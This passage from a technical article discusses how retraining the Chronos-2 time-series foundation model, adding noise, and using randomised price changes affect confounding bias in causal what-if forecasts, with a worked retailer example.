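| All parameters | 78% | 82% | 47%, 10% | 0.25 |
| All parameters, with replay | 83% | 82% | 10%, 11% | 0.32 |
| Added parameters, with replay | 54% | 63% | 1%, 2% | 0.41 |

Over three training runs, the version that lost the least forecast accuracy removed an average of 52 percent of the bias when given only the past of z and 61 percent when also given its future. The improvement is smaller than these percentages suggest, because retraining removed only the part of the bias beyond that of least squares and left the part that comes from the missing common cause. Before retraining, Chronos-2 estimated an effect of 0.47 where there was none, and afterwards it estimated 0.41, almost the same as the 0.42 of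 least squares. The versions that removed more of the bias forecast noticeably worse.

The training examples also affect the model's estimates. When every simulated series had a positive effect, the retrained model estimated an effect of 0.24 where there was none, even in randomised histories. Retraining did not reliably correct responses on real equipment either. The version that needed the fewest resources still responded too weakly in the wind tunnel and too strongly in a similar device with coloured lights.

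Won retrained Chronos-2 for 26 minutes on simulated forced systems and raised its response to between 0.83 and 0.96 of the true size. Retraining also raised the median forecast error on hourly series, measured relative to a simple seasonal forecast, from 0.69 to 0.89. On three of four real machines, classical methods fitted to the same records were still clearly better. Won also found that, without retraining, adding random noise to the recorded output before the model reads it cut the error for the weight on a spring from 0.67 to 0.36. In Bai's confounded histories, adding noise removed a third of the bias when the future of z was available and almost none when it wasn't.

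Thumm and Chen (2026), in *Interventional Time Series Priors for Causal Foundation Models*, generate pairs of ordinary and intervened series so that developers can train a forecaster on interventions from the start. They trained a small network this way, and it predicted about as accurately as a vector autoregression fitted separately to each dataset. However, retraining cannot supply information about a hidden common cause. Any trained model must give the same answer for the two retailers, because their records are identical, even though the effects differ.

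### Adjustment and randomised changes

If the retailer has records of demand, a regression that includes them gives the true effect, −1, as it did for the shop. In a linear system, the analyst needs only past demand, since the effect of a price change doesn't depend on the level of demand. But complete records are hard to get. Suppose the retailer has only a noisy measure of demand, w = z + e, where e has variance 1. Given the price and w, the best estimate of demand is (x + w)/3, so the coefficient on price is −1 + 3 × 1/3 = 0. This is closer to the truth than 0.5, but it wrongly implies that price has no effect.

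The retailer can also randomise, for example by tossing a coin each week to decide whether to add half a unit to the intended price or subtract it. If the analyst gives a forecaster only the final price, the conditional slope changes little, from 0.5 to 0.33, because most of the variation in price still comes from demand and whim. The analyst should enter the intended price and the random part as separate covariates, and change only the random part in the what-if query. A regression with both columns has a coefficient of 0.5 on the intended price and −1 on the random part.

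Randomising prices takes time and loses some sales. With two years of weekly data from one shop, the standard error of the estimate is about 0.46, nearly half the size of the effect. With 16 shops whose demand is unrelated, it is about 0.11. Larger random changes would shorten the experiment but move prices further from what the retailer thinks best. Engineers can often vary a fan or a valve at random at little cost, but a doctor can vary a dose only within the range safe for the patient, and a central bank can hardly set interest rates at random.

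A retailer with a trustworthy estimate of the price effect can still use its forecaster. Suppose the price setter intends to charge 2 units above normal next week, and the owner wants to charge 3. A forecaster trained on the old records correctly predicts sales of 1 at the intended price, because that price is a sign of strong demand. Adding the effect of one further unit gives 1 − 1 = 0, which is the right forecast for the owner's plan. Entering the price of 3 into the forecaster gives 1.5. Using the causal effect alone gives −3, because it ignores what the price setter's intention reveals about demand. Won describes a similar model for heating and cooling buildings, ThermoForce, in which a pretrained forecaster predicts how the building would behave by itself and a separately estimated model adds the response to the controls.
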